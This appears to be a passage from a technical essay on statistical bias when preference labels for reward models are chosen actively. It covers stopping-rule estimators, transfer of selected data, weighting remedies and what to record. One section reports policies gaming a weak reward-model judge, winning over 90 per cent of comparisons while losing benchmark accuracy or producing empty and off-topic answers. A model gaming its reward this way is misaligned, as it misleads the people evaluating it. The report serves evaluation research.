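Statisticians have developed estimators that account for the stopping rule. Robertson and colleagues applied several to the trial on which they based their simulation. The trial tested a cannabis extract for muscle stiffness in people with multiple sclerosis. Stiffness eased in 42 of 143 patients on the extract and 21 of 134 on placebo. The trial had come close to stopping at its interim analysis.

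| Estimate | Difference, in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary difference | 13.7 | 5.4 |
| Median-unbiased | 13.4 | 5.4 |
| Unbiased over all possible trials | 12.8 | 5.4 |
| Unbiased among trials that continue | 17.2 | 7.1 |
| Patients after the interim analysis only | 11.4 | 11.1 |

The corrections give different estimates because they average over different sets of trials. One kind averages over all possible trials, including those that stop on a lucky result, so it lowers the estimate. The second kind averages only over trials that continue, as this one did. Continuing suggests that the early results were, if anything, unlucky, so this correction raises the estimate. Robertson and colleagues lean slightly towards the second kind, although it has a larger standard error.

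When different estimators give answers from 12.8 to 17.2, a team could pick the one it likes. Robertson and colleagues advise choosing the estimator before the data arrive and reporting its result beside the ordinary estimate. Few trials do this. Of 46 group sequential trials that stopped early, three disclosed any correction, and none of 17 trials with response-adaptive randomisation used one.

After choosing a checkpoint, a preference team can buy a few hundred fresh labels for that checkpoint alone and report only those. This is a simpler option that trials usually lack. With 400 labels the margin of error is about five percentage points, but neither the selection nor the stopping rule biases the estimate.

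### What selection does to a training set

Active selection favours hard or unusual pairs, so the labelled set stops resembling ordinary use. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) confirms in experiments that unweighted averages over such data make a model look worse than it is.

Suppose 10 per cent of current pairs are hard, and the reward model gets 45 per cent of the hard pairs and 10 per cent of the easy ones wrong. Its true error rate is 13.5 per cent. If the team selects pairs for labelling so that half are hard, it will measure an error rate of 27.5 per cent on them.

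If the old pairs that serve as the baseline for a later audit were unusually hard, the baseline accuracy is too low, and a real decline could look like no change or even an improvement. The held-out baseline should therefore come from randomly chosen pairs.

Selection by uncertainty can also leave the dataset with no labels where the reward model is confident and wrong. No later adjustment can correct this, because there are no labels there to adjust. Farquhar and colleagues show that if a selection rule gives some pairs no chance of being chosen, the estimated loss omits their contribution, whatever weights the team gives the rest. For example, if the rule never selects 2 per cent of pairs and the model is wrong on 90 per cent of those, the estimated error rate is 1.8 percentage points too low.

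### When a successor inherits the labels

The example team will eventually train a different reward model on the labels it buys now. *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* (2023) quotes Burr Settles's 2009 warning that an actively chosen training set is "inherently tied to the model that was used to generate it".

Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, tested the warning on text classification. They used three older kinds of model, a support vector machine and two neural networks. Each model picked the examples it was most uncertain about from four datasets, and all three were then trained on each selection. For comparison, they also trained each model on the same number of random examples, and they averaged results over ten runs. Once the models had labels for a fifth of the available examples, they did better than with random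 data in 10 of 12 cases when they had chosen the data themselves, but in only 10 of 24 when a different model had chosen it. The differences were usually one or two percentage points. On film reviews, for example, one network reached 67.2 per cent accuracy with random data and 65.1 per cent with the support vector machine's choices.

In the same study, this problem did not appear when models had to recognise names in text. Data chosen by another model beat random data in all four cases, by 0.4 to 1.1 points.

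Transfer also worked better between more similar models. *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers* (Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues, 2023) tested transfer between BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three early language models with the same basic design. Over the whole course of labelling, transferred data beat randomly chosen data in 40 of 72 combinations, did about as well in 15 and did worse in 17. With results from the first 500 labels excluded, it did worse in only five.

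The selection method mattered more than the pair of models. Selecting purely by uncertainty did worse than random selection in 11 of 24 combinations, while BADGE, which selects examples that are both uncertain and different from one another, did worse in 2. Jelenić and colleagues suggest that pure uncertainty concentrates early labels on small clusters of similar examples, and that these clusters differ between models. Requiring variety spreads the labels along the whole boundary between categories, which is in roughly the same position for different models.

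Successive language models are probably closer to these three than to Lowell and colleagues' mixture, so the milder result is the better guide. But both studies used fixed texts with fixed categories. The example team's successor would inherit both responses from an older policy and pairs chosen by an older model, and each problem could make the other worse.

Evidence from reward models is mixed. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) used a small reward model to score 1,000 solutions to each mathematics problem, then used the scores to choose which solutions to label for training other reward models. It estimates that this was 2.6 times as data-efficient as uniform labelling. The model trained on the largest selected set, 200 solutions per problem, performed slightly below the trend, perhaps because the set took so much of the pool that it lacked variety. A larger reward model supplied the labels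 and judged solutions one at a time, so the result may not apply when people compare responses.

Changing the training method can reduce a dataset's usefulness as much as changing the model. In Melikidze and colleagues' experiments, pairs of large-model and small-model responses worked very well for DPO but were poor training data for reward models. A team that chose such pairs for DPO and later switched to a reward model would therefore find its dataset much less useful.

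### When the judge also supplied the labels

Evaluating a policy with the reward model that chose or supplied its labels isn't an independent test. When Oh and colleagues used a weak reward model based on DeBERTa both to supply the labels and to evaluate the policies, the win rate in some runs on harmlessness prompts rose above 90 per cent while accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than 10 points.

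Those are individual runs, and the averages vary widely between random seeds. The most consistent case was a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on random pairs. It won 97.9 per cent of comparisons on average but lost 5.3 points of benchmark accuracy, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points over three seeds. With GPT-5 mini as the judge, the same model won only 85.1 per cent but gained half a point of accuracy, so selecting by win rate alone would favour the policy that lost accuracy.

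The failures were obvious from the responses. A 3-billion-parameter Llama policy trained with the weak judge answered a question about what naphthalene does with a remark about an election. In the run where Gemma learned to give empty responses, average response length fell from 206 characters to 97 in the first 100 of 625 training steps. Tracking response length, reading a few dozen responses and running standard benchmarks would have caught both problems without any new labels.

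Such checks can show that a policy has broken, but they don't measure whether people prefer it. To measure that, the team needs human labels it did not use in training.

### What the remedies cost

The simplest protection is to choose a fixed share of each round's pairs at random. If the example team uses 1,300 labels for its audit, it has 8,700 for training and could choose a fifth of them, 1,740, at random. If a selected label is worth 2.6 random ones, as in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, the random share lowers the value of the purchase by about 12 per cent. If selection does not help, the random share does not reduce that value. The random share would include about 17 pairs from a blind spot that covers 1 per cent of use. If the blind spot covers only 0.1 per cent, the share has an 18 per cent chance of missing it completely.

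A second protection is to choose pairs at random and record each pair's probability of selection. Most selection rules take the pairs with the highest scores. Farquhar and colleagues suggest turning the scores into probabilities instead, so that high-scoring pairs are more likely to be chosen but every pair has some chance. The team can then correct for the selection by giving more weight to pairs that were less likely to be chosen.

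A plain inverse of the probability isn't quite right when the team never labels the same pair twice, because the pool shrinks with each choice. Farquhar and colleagues derive a corrected weight for the *m*th pair chosen:

*v* = 1 + [(*N* − *M*)/(*N* − *m*)] × [1/((*N* − *m* + 1)*q*) − 1]

Here *N* is the number of candidates, *M* the number the team will label and *q* the probability of choosing that pair at that step. If *q* is the same for every remaining pair, all the weights are 1. With 560,000 candidates and 8,700 labels, the first pair chosen gets a weight of about 0.51 if it was twice as likely as average to be chosen, and about 1.98 if it was half as likely as average.

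The weights are useful only if the probabilities are not too uneven. Suppose the team labels the 6,960 highest-scoring pairs and draws another 1,740 at random from the remaining 553,040. Each random pair then represents about 318 candidates, while each selected pair represents only itself. The effective sample size of the weighted dataset is about 1,780, so the selected pairs add almost nothing to it. If the harder half of the candidates are instead four times as likely to be chosen as the easier half, the effective sample size rises to about 5,600, but the team labels fewer of the most informative pairs.

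With small samples, a remedy can add more error than it removes by correcting the bias. Nie and colleagues compared several remedies in simulations with 8 to 40 observations, where the bias was large. The table shows each method's mean squared error as a share of the ordinary average's, for a rule that picks the current leader 90 per cent of the time and otherwise picks at random.

| Remedy | Squared error compared with the ordinary average |
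|---|---|
| Inverse-probability weights | 244–399% |
| A second, separate observation each time, used only for estimation | 123–135% |
| A likelihood that accounts for the selection rule | 52–94% |

Inverse-probability weighting removed the bias but added far more random error. The likelihood method did best, but it requires the analyst to know the exact selection rule and add random noise to it before collection starts. None of these methods can repair a dataset collected without such preparation. With thousands of labels per model, the bias is usually small enough that the team can keep the ordinary average.

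The most dependable remedy is a set of evaluation labels that nobody uses for training, selecting pairs, choosing checkpoints or deciding when to stop. The 650 audit labels on new pairs take 6.5 per cent of the example team's budget. If the team uses them to pick the best of eight checkpoints, it needs another set to report that checkpoint's score.

### When to reweight training data

Weights that improve an estimate do not always improve a trained model. Farquhar and colleagues tested their weights for both estimation and training. In linear regression, weighted training gave clearly better predictions. The model could only fit a straight line to curved data, so without weights, the unusual points that selection favoured pulled the line away from the ordinary ones.

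For a small neural network that classified images, weighted training did about as well as unweighted training or slightly worse. The proposed explanation is that a flexible model fits its training examples too closely, which makes its training loss too low, while selecting hard examples makes that loss too high. The two errors partly cancel, and weighting removes only the second. Added variance does not explain the result, because the weights often made the estimated loss less variable as well as less biased.

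Variance becomes a problem when a few weights are very large, as when each random pair counts 318 times as much as a selected one. A reward model trained with those weights would learn almost entirely from the 1,740 random pairs and could overfit them.

A sensible default for a reward model built on a large language model is therefore to train on selected labels without these weights and use the weights for evaluation, where Farquhar and colleagues found little downside. This default is uncertain because their networks were image classifiers with about 80,000 parameters. A reward model that sees 110,000 comparisons once may overfit less, which would leave less overfitting for the selection bias to cancel. The team can train one model with the weights and one without, then compare them on randomly chosen pairs that neither has seen.

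### What to record

Most of these corrections depend on facts that are easy to save during collection and hard to recover later.

| Record | What it allows later |
|---|---|
| The prompt, both complete responses and the order in which the rater saw them | Relabelling, and checks for raters who favour the first response |
| The version and settings of the model that wrote each response, and the response's probability | Importance weights for a new policy |
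| The choice, including ties and skipped pairs, with the date, an anonymous rater code and the version of the instructions | Finding labels that a rule change has made out of date |
| Repeated judgements of a pair, kept separate | Measuring how far raters agree |
| Whether the pair was random or selected, the version of the reward model that scored it, and its selection probability | A fair baseline for the next audit, and weights for evaluation |
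| The candidates that the team did not label | A new selection by a later model |
| The planned split between models, the number of looks and the reason for stopping | Corrected estimates of win rates |
| Every use of the label, such as training or choosing a checkpoint | Knowing which labels can still serve as an independent test |

Storage costs almost nothing. Eight responses to each of 20,000 prompts make 160,000 responses, or about 320 megabytes at two kilobytes each. Staff time costs more, because someone has to keep the version numbers accurate from one round to the next.

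The selection probability is the easiest item to lose because it depends on the reward model and the candidate pool at selection, and both change in the next round. A team that neither logged the probability nor saved the model and the pool can still train on the labels, but it can't work out what population they represent.
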